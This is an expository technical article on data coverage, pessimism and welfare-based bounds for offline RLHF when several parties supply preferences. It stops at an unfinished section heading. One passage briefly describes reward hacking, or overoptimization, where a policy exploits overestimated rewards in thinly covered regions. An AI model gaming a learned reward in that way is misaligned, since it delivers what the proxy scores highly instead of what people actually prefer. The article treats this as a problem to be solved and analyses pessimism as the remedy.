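# Per-group data coverage in offline reinforcement learning from the feedback of several parties

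## What does it mean for preference data to cover a policy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on human judgements instead of a hand-written objective. People compare pairs of outputs, an algorithm estimates from their choices how much they value each output, and further training makes the system more likely to produce outputs with high estimated values. Developers use RLHF to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant. Researchers call the system a policy, which is a rule that assigns a response, or a probability distribution over responses, to every prompt.

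Most of the theory assumes a single source of preferences. In practice, the people who supply the comparisons may have lasting disagreements, and the developer may still have to release one policy for all of them. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. It calls each lasting source of preferences a party, which may be one person or a stakeholder group with many annotators, and assumes that every comparison is labeled with its party. Learning is offline, so the algorithm receives a fixed set of comparisons and cannot ask for more during training. The paper first circulated in March 2024 as *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*. It has since been rewritten, and the two versions differ in some theorems and definitions.

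When a data set is fixed, it matters which comparisons it contains. If a group has never judged anything like the responses a policy gives, even a large number of its comparisons will be a poor guide to how well that policy serves the group. Coverage is the technical term for how well the responses in the data match those a policy gives. The idea predates the theory for several parties and is easier to understand with one.

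### Comparisons and rewards

One party's data are n records. Each has a prompt s, two responses a₁ and a₀, and a label y, which is 1 if the party preferred a₁ and 0 if it preferred a₀. Getting from such records to a policy takes an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Every response has a numerical reward r(s, a), and the probability of choosing a₁ is the logistic function of the gap between the two rewards:

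P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ = r(s, a₁) − r(s, a₀).

A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. The party may contradict itself, but less often as the gap between the two responses grows.

Since only the gap enters the formula, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability. Comparisons therefore reveal only differences in reward between responses. This can help when numerical ratings contain an unknown disturbance tied to the prompt, and *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on differences within a prompt removes it. However, differences carry no information about any feature that takes the same value for all responses to a prompt. That loss is harmless for a single party, because the ranking of policies depends only on gaps, but it can matter with several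 parties, as the welfare functions below show.

The theory also needs to link responses, so that a judgement about one gives information about others. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes a linear reward, r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a known list of d numbers that describes the prompt and response, and θ is an unknown list of d weights. The Euclidean norms of φ and θ have known upper limits, L and B. For a language model, φ can be the output of the pretrained network with its last layer removed. Keeping φ fixed is a simplification, because developers often continue to train the features along with the weights.

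Under a linear reward, a comparison gives information about θ only through the feature difference x = φ(s, a₁) − φ(s, a₀), so the differences in the data determine coverage.

### Covariance, radius and coefficient

The comparison covariance Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the feature differences x in the n records. For a direction u in feature space, uᵀΣu is the average squared component of x along u. A large value means that the party has often judged pairs that differ along u, and zero means that it has never judged such a pair.

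Next comes the error of the estimate. Let θ̂ be the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights under which the observed choices are most probable. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ)) ≤ Γ, with Γ = (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

The left side is the estimation error measured in the norm given by Σ, Γ is the confidence radius, and C is a universal constant. This norm gives heavy weight to errors along well-explored directions, so the bound forces them to be small, but it gives no weight to errors along unexplored directions, which may be as large as the limit B allows. If some directions are unexplored, one adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to Σ, which adds a term λB² inside the radius.

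The proof shows that the negative log-likelihood curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, measured in the Σ norm, and that the random part of its gradient at the true θ is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n). Together these keep the minimum close to the true θ. Here γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward gaps that the model permits, which is 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)) in the proof (the statement of the lemma prints LB for 2LB). The value of 1/γ is about 9.5 if gaps can reach 2, and about 405 if they can reach 6. A party that is nearly certain of every choice gives little information about how large its gaps are. Because γ can be tiny, the bounds are better evidence of how the error scales with the data than of its size in any application.

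What remains is to turn an error in θ into an error in the value of a policy. Write μ(π) for the average feature vector of policy π, that is, the mean of φ(s, π(s)) over prompts. The value of the policy is V(π) = θ·μ(π), and its coverage coefficient is

c(π) = ‖Σ^(−1/2) μ(π)‖ = √(μ(π)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ(π)).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the estimated value of π differs from its true value by at most Γ·c(π). The radius Γ is a property of the whole data set, while the coefficient c(π) depends on both the data set and the policy. A large coefficient means that the policy's average response points in a direction that the party has rarely judged. This coefficient is known in the literature as a concentratability coefficient.

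Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of the theory, that coverage in this sense requires data only in the direction of the policy's mean feature vector, not in every direction in which its features vary. Suppose a policy's responses have features (1, 5) on half of the prompts and (1, −5) on the other half. The mean is (1, 0), so the data can cover the policy even if the party never judged a pair of responses that differ in the second feature.

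The coefficient needs a correction, because comparisons give differences between features while μ(π) is an average of features. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single prompt and two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison between them has a difference of (0, 1), up to sign, so the data contain no information about the first coordinate, and the coefficient of the first response grows without limit as λ goes to zero. But the first coordinate is the same for both responses, so it isn't needed to choose between them. Subtracting a reference vector v from all features fixes the problem without changing the ranking of policies. With v = (1, 0), the coefficient is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as v. From here on, c(π) is the coefficient after this subtraction. Zhong and colleagues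 define their coefficient without a reference vector.

The simplest case shows what the product of radius and coefficient measures. Take one prompt, and let each response have a coordinate of its own, so that response j has a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere (a one-hot vector). A reference response has the zero vector, and every comparison sets some response against the reference. If N_j of the n comparisons involve response j, then Σ is a diagonal matrix with entries N_j/n, and the policy that always gives response j has c = √(n/N_j). Write the radius as Γ = K/√n, where K collects everything that does not depend on n. Then

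Γ · c = (K/√n) · √(n/N_j) = K/√N_j.

The total n has cancelled, so only comparisons that bear on the target response reduce the product. Suppose a party has made 1,000 comparisons, 40 of them about the target response. The coefficient is 5 and the product is K/√40, or about 0.16K. If the party makes 9,000 more comparisons, all about other responses, the radius falls by a factor of √10, the coefficient rises by the same factor to 15.8, and the product is still about 0.16K.

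Comparisons can also place a response relative to the reference indirectly. Suppose that the party has compared response j only with response k, N₁ times, and response k with the reference, N₂ times. Inverting the covariance gives Γ·c = K·√(1/N₁ + 1/N₂), so the smaller count contributes the larger term. If the party has compared k with the reference only ten times, a thousand comparisons between j and k do little to place j relative to the reference.

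### Pessimism and the one-party theorem

Picking the policy with the highest estimated value is risky because it favours policies whose values are overestimated, and the largest overestimates occur where data are thin. Practitioners call the result reward hacking or overoptimization. As training goes on, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward first rises and then falls.

Pessimism is the standard remedy in offline learning. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains it as the reverse of a principle from online learning, where an algorithm does well to overrate uncertain actions because it can try them and collect new data about them. The paper adds that the same optimism offline leads to a confident choice of poorly supported actions, with no chance of correction before deployment.

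The procedure of Zhu and colleagues begins with the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂. Around it they draw the confidence set, which contains all weights within distance Γ of θ̂ in the Σ norm. They then score every policy by the lowest value that any weights in the set give it. For a set of this shape the minimum has a closed form, the estimated value minus a penalty:

V⁻(π) = θ̂·(μ(π) − v) − Γ·c(π).

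The algorithm returns the policy π̂ with the highest score V⁻. Two policies with the same estimated value can have very different scores, with the better-covered policy scoring higher.

The guarantee takes a few lines to derive. Let π be the policy against which one wants to measure π̂, called the comparator, and measure all values relative to v. Then

V(π) − V(π̂) = (V(π) − V⁻(π)) + (V⁻(π) − V⁻(π̂)) + (V⁻(π̂) − V(π̂)).

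The second bracket is at most zero, because π̂ has the highest score of all policies. So is the third whenever the confidence set contains the true weights, since the score is then a lower bound on the true value. Only the first bracket is left. It is at most 2Γ·c(π): one Γ·c(π) for the distance from the true value to the estimate, and another for the distance from the estimate down to the score. Absorbing the 2 into the constant gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss against the comparator is at most

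(C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) · c(π).

The coefficient of the learned policy π̂ dropped out of this bound along with the third bracket, and removing that coefficient is the whole benefit of pessimism.

Zhu and colleagues state the theorem for the optimal policy and remark that it also holds for any other comparator. These guarantees all hold at once whenever the confidence set contains the true weights, so we can use the comparator that gives the highest guaranteed value. Suppose that Γ is 0.02, that the best policy has value 1.0 and coefficient 20, and that a more conventional policy has value 0.9 and coefficient 2. The learned policy's guaranteed value is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 when compared with the best policy, and 0.9 − 0.08 = 0.82 when compared with the conventional one. When the data cover the optimal policy badly, the useful guarantee is that the learned policy does about as well as the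 best policy that the data do cover.

In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid the dependence on the coefficient. For d above 6 and enough data, Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which the optimal policy has a coefficient of at most Λ and every algorithm, pessimistic or not, can lose a constant times Λ·√(d/n).

### An example where maximum likelihood fails

The same paper gives a small problem on which acting greedily on the maximum-likelihood estimate fails and pessimism succeeds. The problem has a single prompt with four responses, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every response, so it does not affect the rewards.

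| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1, all against a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 against a₁, one against a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one, against a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

The first weight separates good responses from bad ones here, and only the single comparison of a₂ with a₃ gives any information about it. The party prefers a₃ by a reward gap of 1, but under the Bradley–Terry model it still has about a 27 per cent chance of choosing a₂. If it does, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the first weight is positive, and the greedy policy picks a₁ or a₂ instead of a₄ and loses at least 1. More data do not help, because all the additional comparisons are between a₁ and a₂, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected loss exceeds 0.1 no matter how large n is. Their theorem states this for every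 n above 1, though the printed proof argues it only for n above 500.

With a₃ as the reference, the coefficient of a₄ is √(n/(n − 1)), barely above 1. The coefficients of a₁ and a₂ are about √n, so the penalty on each stays near K however large n becomes. Whenever the confidence set contains the truth, a₁ scores at most −0.9 and a₂ at most −1, while the reference scores exactly 0, so the pessimistic policy never picks either bad response. With few comparisons it may choose a₃ and lose 0.1, and with many it chooses a₄. Its loss is at most of order log(1/δ)/√n.

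How often a response occurs in the data is a sound measure of its coverage only if responses share no features, as in the one-hot case. In this example, the data cover a₄ almost perfectly even though nobody has judged it, because its features equal the difference between those of a₁ and a₂, which the party has compared n − 1 times. Response a₁ is badly covered, although it appears in nearly every record. In general, we have to count comparisons along the relevant direction, and that count depends on the feature map as much as on the annotators.

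### Covering one policy and covering all of them

The greedy method maximizes the estimated value instead of the pessimistic score. In the three-bracket argument, the second bracket is then still at most zero, but the third can be positive, because the estimate may exceed the true value of the chosen policy by up to Γ times that policy's coefficient. We don't know in advance which policy the method will choose, so a guarantee must assume that the data cover every policy it might choose, and the bound contains the largest coefficient among them. This assumption is called all-policy coverage. The pessimistic method needs only single-policy coverage, which means that the data cover the comparator.

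How much this saves depends on the problem. In the one-hot case with k responses, spreading the comparisons evenly covers all of them best, and gives each policy that always gives one response a coefficient of √k. Concentrating the comparisons on one good response brings the coefficient for that response close to 1. For general linear features, if the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is σ, every policy has a coefficient of at most L/√σ before a reference is subtracted, so covering all policies amounts to exploring every direction that some policy could exploit. The gap can be very large when there are several decision steps. Jiang and Xie describe a decision tree in which each path is a separate policy. With two actions and 20 steps there are more than a million paths, and for any data set, some policy has a coverage coefficient (in their version, a ratio of probabilities) at least as large as the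 number of paths.

One still cannot fully check single-policy coverage before learning, because the optimal policy, and therefore its coefficient, depends on the unknown true rewards. But one can compute the coefficient of any given candidate policy from the prompts, the features and the pairs in the data, without using the labels.

### Work since 2023

This line of work began with the theorem of Zhu and colleagues, and later papers have relaxed its assumptions. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of a linear reward and proves that its method competes with any policy that the data cover. The paper also shows how little a thin data set constrains training. Suppose there are three responses, a, b and c, and the data contain only one comparison, in which a beats b. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the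 policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, then drives the probability of b to zero but leaves the split between a and c open, even if c is the worst of the three. To fix this, the paper adds a term that makes the policy imitate well-covered responses.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism to a language model's reward model. The reward model is fine-tuned to give low relative scores to the responses that a search would select, while still predicting the recorded preferences. On a standard summarization data set, using this reward model to pick the best of several samples raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent. This was done without the usual safeguard, a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for departing from the original model. Zhu and colleagues had already interpreted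 that penalty as a rough form of pessimism. Xu's group argues that it is too rough, because it also excludes good policies that lie far from the data.

When the KL penalty is part of the objective, the number of samples needed for an error of ε can grow like 1/ε, rather than 1/ε² as in the theorem above. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), pessimistic methods reach this faster rate under single-policy coverage, while methods without pessimism need all-policy coverage or incur an exponential factor. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) also describes pessimism as provably beneficial in this setting. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) leaves open whether pessimism is still necessary at large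 temperatures, where the penalty is heavy. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also uses single-policy coverage, for comparisons between whole sequences of actions. For linear rewards, the basic form of the guarantee is still the product of a radius and a coefficient.

### Several parties and three kinds of welfare

With M parties, each party m has its own weights θ_m, its own covariance Σ_m, and its own coefficient c_m for each policy. One party's comparisons can cover a policy well while another's cover it badly, and the bound of Zhong and colleagues contains the largest of these coefficients. Identifying the best policy for all parties also requires a definition of "best".

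Simply pooling the comparisons does not avoid the question. Zhong and colleagues give an example with three alternatives. Half of the population assigns them rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half assigns 0, 1/2 and 1. In the pooled data every pair comes out even, so a single reward model cannot tell the compromise in the middle from either extreme. Keeping the party labels preserves the two sets of rewards, and a welfare function then combines the values V₁(π), …, V_M(π) into one number. Utilitarian welfare is their arithmetic mean, Nash welfare their geometric mean, and egalitarian welfare their minimum. An invented case with two parties shows that the three can disagree:

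| Policy | Value to party 1 | Value to party 2 | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | **6.0** | 4.5 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | **5.3** | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | **5** |

Utilitarian welfare selects A because party 1's large gain outweighs party 2's loss. Egalitarian welfare selects C. Nash welfare selects B. It multiplies the parties' values, so it favors a higher total but falls steeply when any value approaches zero. All three belong to the family of power means and give the parties equal weight. Zhong and colleagues describe this equal weighting as a normative choice.

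A geometric mean needs positive values, so the paper adds a constant C₀ to every reward, large enough to keep all values above zero. The constant cancels from every comparison, so no data can determine it, but it can change the Nash choice, as the paper acknowledges. Adding 10 to every value in the table changes the Nash scores to 15.49 for A, 15.43 for B and 15 for C, so A now wins, while the utilitarian and egalitarian choices stay the same. The egalitarian choice can change when only one party's values shift. If party 2's values alone rise by 4, the minimum is highest under B. Neither shift changes the utilitarian choice, but that choice does depend on the scale of the rewards, which the Bradley–Terry model sets by how consistently a party chooses. A party that chooses more consistently has larger reward gaps and so has more influence on the mean.

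## Why does the worst-covered party set the bound, and when does it not?

The published guarantees for several parties contain a single coverage number, the largest coefficient of any party. Taken at face value, one badly covered group among a hundred weakens the guarantee as much as a hundred badly covered groups would. Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, the first version of the paper, write utilitarian welfare as a sum over the M parties. Their Theorem 5 then limits the loss of the learned policy to a constant times

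M · Γ · C*, where C* = max over m of c_m(π*).

Here π* is the policy with the highest welfare, and Γ is a confidence radius that all parties share. Dividing by M turns the sum into a mean and leaves Γ·C*, the one-party bound with the worst-covered party's coefficient.

For utilitarian welfare, this maximum can overstate the loss by a factor of up to M. Roughly the same is true for Nash welfare, provided no party's value is close to zero. For egalitarian welfare, the maximum usually doesn't overstate the loss. Seeing why requires keeping the parties' errors separate for as long as possible.

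### A bound with separate errors

The derivation below gives each party its own covariance Σ_m, number of comparisons n_m and radius Γ_m. It extends the one-party argument of Zhu and colleagues and is not a theorem in either version of the multi-party paper. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), which is about training for the worst-off group, also uses a separate covariance and sample count for each group. It notes that when a group has few samples, the data control the error in only a few directions and the confidence bound is relatively large.

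Apply the one-party radius to each party with a failure probability of δ/M instead of δ:

Γ_m = (C/γ) · √((d + log(M/δ)) / n_m).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all M confidence sets then contain the true weights simultaneously. The radius depends on M only through a logarithm. The results below don't depend on this particular radius, so a smaller one can replace it, such as one derived from a representation that the parties share.

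Let V_m(π) be party m's gain from policy π over a fixed reference policy with average features v. Then V_m(π) = θ_m·(μ(π) − v), and the pessimistic value is

V_m⁻(π) = θ̂_m·(μ(π) − v) − Γ_m·c_m(π).

For Nash welfare, the constant C₀ is added to both. The choice of reference, like any shift of the zero point, can change how Nash and egalitarian welfare rank policies, because it determines when two parties count as equally well off.

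Let W be any of the three welfare functions. The algorithm gives each policy the score W⁻(π), which is the welfare of the M pessimistic values, and returns the policy π̂ with the highest score. For any comparator π,

W(π) − W(π̂) = (W(π) − W⁻(π)) + (W⁻(π) − W⁻(π̂)) + (W⁻(π̂) − W(π̂)).

As with one party, the second and third brackets are at most zero. With several parties, the argument for the third bracket also uses the fact that none of the three welfare functions falls when a party's value rises. The bound therefore does not depend on the coverage of the learned policy for any party.

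Only the first bracket remains, the gap between the comparator's welfare and its score. For each party, the error in it satisfies

0 ≤ V_m(π) − V_m⁻(π) ≤ 2Γ_m·c_m(π).

We write b_m for the upper limit. The argument so far is the same for all three kinds of welfare, but it differs between them once the M errors have to be combined into one number.

### Averaging the errors

For utilitarian welfare the step is a subtraction. The mean of the true values minus the mean of the pessimistic values is the mean of the errors, so

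W(π) − W(π̂) ≤ (b₁ + … + b_M) / M.

If the developer gives the parties unequal weights w_m that sum to 1, the bound is the weighted average Σ w_m·b_m. Suppose that b_m is 0.02 for 99 parties and 1 for one party. With equal weights, the average is about 0.03, while the maximum is 1.

Nash welfare takes one more step. The geometric mean is a concave function of the parties' values, so its graph never rises above a tangent plane. Taking the tangent at the pessimistic values, which must all be positive, gives

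W(π) − W⁻(π) ≤ (1/M) · Σ (W⁻(π) / V_m⁻(π)) · b_m.

Each party's error has a weight proportional to 1/V_m⁻(π). The weights add up to 1 when all pessimistic values are equal and to more than 1 otherwise (the sum is the ratio of their geometric to their harmonic mean). The weighted sum of errors is therefore a weighted average multiplied by a factor that grows with inequality among the pessimistic values. Thin data for party m increase b_m and also lower V_m⁻(π), which increases the weight on b_m.

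The same tangent argument works for the other power means. In the first version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues present a family of welfare functions with a parameter α, which is 1 for utilitarian welfare and 0 for Nash welfare and tends to minus infinity for the egalitarian kind. In power-mean form, the weight on party m's error is

(1/M) · (W⁻ / V_m⁻)^(1 − α).

At α = 1, all weights are 1/M. At α = −1, a party whose pessimistic value is half the welfare score has a weight of 4/M. As α falls further, the weight moves to the party with the lowest pessimistic value. So a party gets more weight when its pessimistic value is low, and poor coverage is only one reason it may be low.

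### The minimum, and how slack helps

Under egalitarian welfare, W(π) is the lowest value any party gets under the comparator π. Party m's slack, slack_m, is the amount by which its value under π exceeds W(π), so the worst-off party has zero slack.

Party m's pessimistic value is at least V_m(π) − b_m, which equals W(π) + slack_m − b_m. The lowest pessimistic value is therefore at least W(π) minus the largest of the differences b_m − slack_m, and

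W(π) − W(π̂) ≤ max over m of (b_m − slack_m).

If we ignore slack, this becomes the worst-party bound, max b_m. With slack, a badly covered party affects the bound only to the extent that its possible error exceeds its lead over the worst-off party. Suppose the comparator gives party 1 a value of 0.5, with b₁ = 0.05, and party 2 a value of 0.9, with b₂ = 0.3. Party 2's error limit is six times party 1's, but its slack is 0.4, so the loss is at most 0.05. If b₂ were 0.6, the limit on the loss would be 0.2.

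Slack depends on the true rewards, which nobody knows. There is a version that one can compute. Let V_m⁺(π) be the estimated value plus Γ_m·c_m(π), the highest value that the confidence set allows. Then the egalitarian loss against π is at most

min over m of V_m⁺(π) − min over m of V_m⁻(π).

In the example, if the estimates equal the true values, this gives 0.525 − 0.475 = 0.05, the same as before. A developer can compute it for any candidate policy.

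I would be wary of leaning on slack, though, without asking where it comes from.

A party's slack is a difference between two parties' values, so it depends on the zero point and scale of each party's rewards. If two parties have the same ranking and both prefer the comparator to the reference, the one that chooses more consistently has larger reward gaps and therefore more slack.

The table compares the three bounds in a simple case where ten parties each get a value of 1 from the comparator. The data determine nine of these values exactly, and the tenth party's error equals its limit b.

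| b for the tenth party | Utilitarian loss | Nash loss | Egalitarian loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

The Nash loss stays close to the utilitarian loss while the error is moderate, and equals the egalitarian loss once the tenth party's pessimistic value reaches zero. How large the error must be for that to happen depends on the constant C₀. If we add 10 to every value, the Nash loss in the last row falls from 1 to about 0.10. The effect of one group's missing data therefore depends on C₀, which comparisons cannot determine.

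### How the published proofs reach the maximum

The current version of the paper mostly follows the same steps. The utilitarian proof in Appendix B.5 averages the parties' errors before replacing each party's coefficient with the largest one, C*. The Nash proof in Appendix B.2 uses the three brackets, and its Lemma B.4 divides each party's error by that party's pessimistic value. This also gives an average, to which Zhong and colleagues then apply C*. In the egalitarian proof, by contrast, Lemma B.7 bounds the difference between two minima by the largest difference for any one party, so the proof uses a maximum over parties from the start.

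For utilitarian and Nash welfare, stating the bound in terms of the worst-covered party is a convenience that shortens the theorem. It loosens the bound only slightly when all parties have similar coverage, and most when one small group has little data and everyone else has plenty.

A second simplification is that the current version uses the smallest n_m for all parties when they have different numbers of comparisons. The bound may then multiply one party's radius by another's coefficient. In the one-hot case, the product of a party's radius and coefficient depends only on how many of its comparisons involve the target response. Suppose party A has made 10,000 comparisons, 100 of which involve that response, and party B has made 100, all of which involve it. Each party's own product is K/10. But the smallest sample gives a radius of K/10 and the largest coefficient is 10, so the bound uses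 a product of K, which is ten times too large for either party. Even for egalitarian welfare, where the bound should contain a maximum, it should be the maximum of the parties' own products.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also defines a coverage coefficient for each labeler and uses the worst coverage of the optimal policy in any labeler's data in its proof. Its algorithm uses a pessimistic median of the labelers' estimated weights, and part of its loss comes from the distance between that median and the average. The utilitarian bound above therefore doesn't apply to it without further work.

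The first version of the multi-party paper requires more coverage than the current argument needs. For Nash and egalitarian welfare, it sets the zero point of each party's reward at the lowest reward any response to the prompt would give that party. Error in this zero point adds to the error in the policy's value, so C* also includes the coefficients of each party's least-liked response, once under its true weights and once under the pessimistic ones. Each party's data must therefore cover responses that no sensible policy would give. Utilitarian welfare needs no zero point, and Zhong and colleagues describe its coverage condition as more relaxed. They also mention using the reward under a reference policy as the zero point. The data then only have to cover the difference μ(π) − v, which a party can judge directly by comparing responses from the two policies.

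That version also applies the welfare function separately at each prompt and then averages over prompts, and this order affects coverage. The policy in the earlier example has features (1, 5) on half of the prompts and (1, −5) on the other half. An error in the second weight cancels if we average a party's value over prompts first, but it may not cancel if we first take the minimum over parties at each prompt, because the party may be the worst off on only one half of the prompts. The derivation then gives an average over prompts of the largest 2Γ_m·c_m at each prompt, and the worst-covered party can change from prompt to prompt. The coefficient in the first version's theorems uses average features, which do not in general limit such errors.

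### A lower bound with identical parties

The bounds so far are upper bounds, which may be larger than the true loss. A lower bound shows how much of the loss no algorithm can avoid. Theorem 3.5 in the current version is a lower bound, and it could naturally be read as proof that the worst-covered party's coefficient has to appear.

Its proof does not support that reading, because Zhong and colleagues copy one hard problem and one data set to all M parties. Every party then has the same weights, covariance and coefficient, so the arithmetic mean, geometric mean and minimum of the M values are equal, as are the average and maximum of the M coefficients. The theorem shows that a loss of this order is unavoidable when every party is badly covered, but it does not establish this for one badly covered party among many well-covered ones.

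The first version, which assumes that the reward weights of all parties lie in one unknown r-dimensional subspace of the feature space, has a similar theorem. Its lower bound is of order C·M·√(r/n), where C is a cap on the coefficient. The factor M does not settle the question either, because that version defines Nash welfare as a product of values instead of a geometric mean, which puts its losses on a different scale. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adapts the one-party construction to give a lower bound of order √(d/n), which has no term for any labeler's coverage.

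### A hard problem with one badly covered party

A better test is to place the one-party lower bound inside a problem where the parties differ. Zhu and colleagues' construction has d/3 equally likely prompts, each with three responses. Response a₃ has zero features and therefore zero reward. Each of the other two has its own feature coordinate for each prompt. Response a₂ has a known positive reward, and the reward of a₁ is either higher or lower than that by Δ, independently for each prompt.

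The data compare a₁ and a₂ only with a₃, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve a₁ (2 per cent for Λ = 10). The coefficient of the best policy is then at most Λ. Each prompt has about 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons that involve a₁, too few to reliably detect a difference Δ of order Λ·√(d/n). Any algorithm therefore picks the wrong response on a constant fraction of prompts in some of these problems, so its expected loss there is of order Λ·√(d/n).

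Now suppose this is party 1's problem and there are M − 1 other parties. Every response has one more feature, equal to 1 for a₁ and a₂ and 0 for a₃. Party 1 puts no weight on this feature. The others put weight only on this feature, in the amount h, so they value a₁ and a₂ equally at h, which is higher than any reward party 1 can get. If the others compare a₁ with a₃ as often as they compare a₂ with a₃, their coefficients are at most √2. The extra feature does not increase party 1's coefficient, because the features of the best policy are still an average of differences that party 1 has judged.

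The other parties' comparisons reveal h but nothing about party 1's weights, so party 1's problem remains as hard as before, however many comparisons they supply. To satisfy the assumption of a shared r-dimensional subspace, the construction uses r − 1 dimensions for party 1's problem and one for the extra feature. Knowing this subspace can only help the algorithm. Party 1's unavoidable loss is of order C·√(r/n), where C is the cap on the coefficient and n is the number of comparisons from party 1.

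Under egalitarian welfare this is the loss of the whole policy. Party 1 is the worst off under every policy, because using a₃ on some prompts lowers the others' values and party 1's highest possible value in the same proportion. The minimum is always party 1's value, and the loss is of order

C · √(r/n).

Under utilitarian welfare with equal weights, the other parties do not care whether the policy picks a₁ or a₂, and party 1's loss enters the mean with a weight of 1/M. The loss that no algorithm can avoid is of order

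(C/M) · √(r/n).

The utilitarian upper bound behaves in the same way when C is large compared with M, because party 1 contributes b₁/M and the others contribute little. Nash welfare falls in between. Its loss is at least party 1's loss times W*/(M·V₁*), where W* and V₁* are the Nash welfare and party 1's value under the best policy. Since party 1 is the worst off, W* exceeds V₁*, so this factor is larger than the utilitarian 1/M.

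The problem also shows how much slack can matter. Suppose party 1's comparisons stay the same, but it puts so much weight on the extra feature that it is better off than the others whether the policy picks a₁ or a₂. The minimum is then the others' value. They are indifferent between the two responses, so an algorithm that avoids a₃ has no egalitarian loss, even though party 1's coverage coefficient has not changed.

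The first version's upper bound assumes that the parties' weights spread out over all r dimensions of the subspace. A construction with only two different weight vectors violates this assumption when r is above 2, and one with identical parties violates it even more. For egalitarian welfare, the construction can meet the assumption by letting the other parties' weights vary, as long as those parties stay better off than party 1 and reveal nothing about party 1's weights. The dependence on r is also unsettled, because the leading term of the first version's upper bound grows with r while the lower bound grows with √r. Zhong and colleagues connect this gap to an open problem in classical estimation.

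### When a party's data do not cover the policy at all

Suppose a party has never judged any pair that would help place the comparator relative to the reference. Its comparison covariance is then zero in some direction where μ(π) differs from v, so its coefficient is infinite. Only the assumption that θ_m has norm at most B still limits the error, keeping it below 2B·‖μ(π) − v‖.

The infinite coefficient reflects a real lack of information. If a party has never compared two responses, even indirectly, its data are equally likely whether it prefers the first by g or the second by g. An algorithm that picks the first with probability p loses (1 − p)·g in the first case and p·g in the second, so it loses at least g/2 in one of them. If this party is the worst off, the egalitarian loss is at least g/2 no matter how much data the others supply, and the utilitarian loss is at least g/(2M) if the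 others are indifferent.

If one party's data does not cover the comparator, the guarantee for egalitarian welfare is vacuous unless that party has enough slack. For utilitarian welfare, the average form of the bound can still be informative, because one uncovered party among a hundred, with an error of at most 1, adds at most 0.01. The worst-party form is uninformative for both kinds of welfare.

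The guarantee is still useful for other comparators, as it is with one party. But each party's data must now cover the comparator, unless that party has enough slack or little weight.

The set of such policies can be much smaller than the set that any one party covers. Suppose responses have two features, tone and accuracy. One group has compared responses that differ only in tone, and another has compared responses that differ only in accuracy. Each group's data cover many policies, but the only policies that both cover are those with the same average tone and accuracy as the reference.

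The reference policy is always covered, because for that policy μ(π) − v is zero, and so is every party's coefficient. The learned policy therefore has at least the welfare of the reference whenever the confidence sets contain the true weights, even if some parties have supplied no data. Under egalitarian welfare, no party ends up worse off than under the reference, because the smallest gain over it cannot be negative. Under utilitarian welfare, only the mean gain is guaranteed not to be negative, so an uncovered party may end up worse off. The theorems of Zhong and colleagues do not give a guarantee relative to the reference, because their coefficient has no reference vector.

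The drawback of this protection is that if one party has no data, the egalitarian method returns the reference policy, or one with the same average features, regardless of the other parties' comparisons. This happens because the pessimistic value for the party without data is −B·‖μ(π) − v‖, which is negative for every policy whose average features differ from the reference.

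## Which policy is chosen when a small group's data are thin?

Having only a few comparisons from a group is less extreme than having none, but it can still change the response that everyone receives. The bounds limit how much welfare a pessimistic rule can lose, but they do not determine whose preferred response it picks. An invented example with exact numbers illustrates this.

### Two parties and four responses

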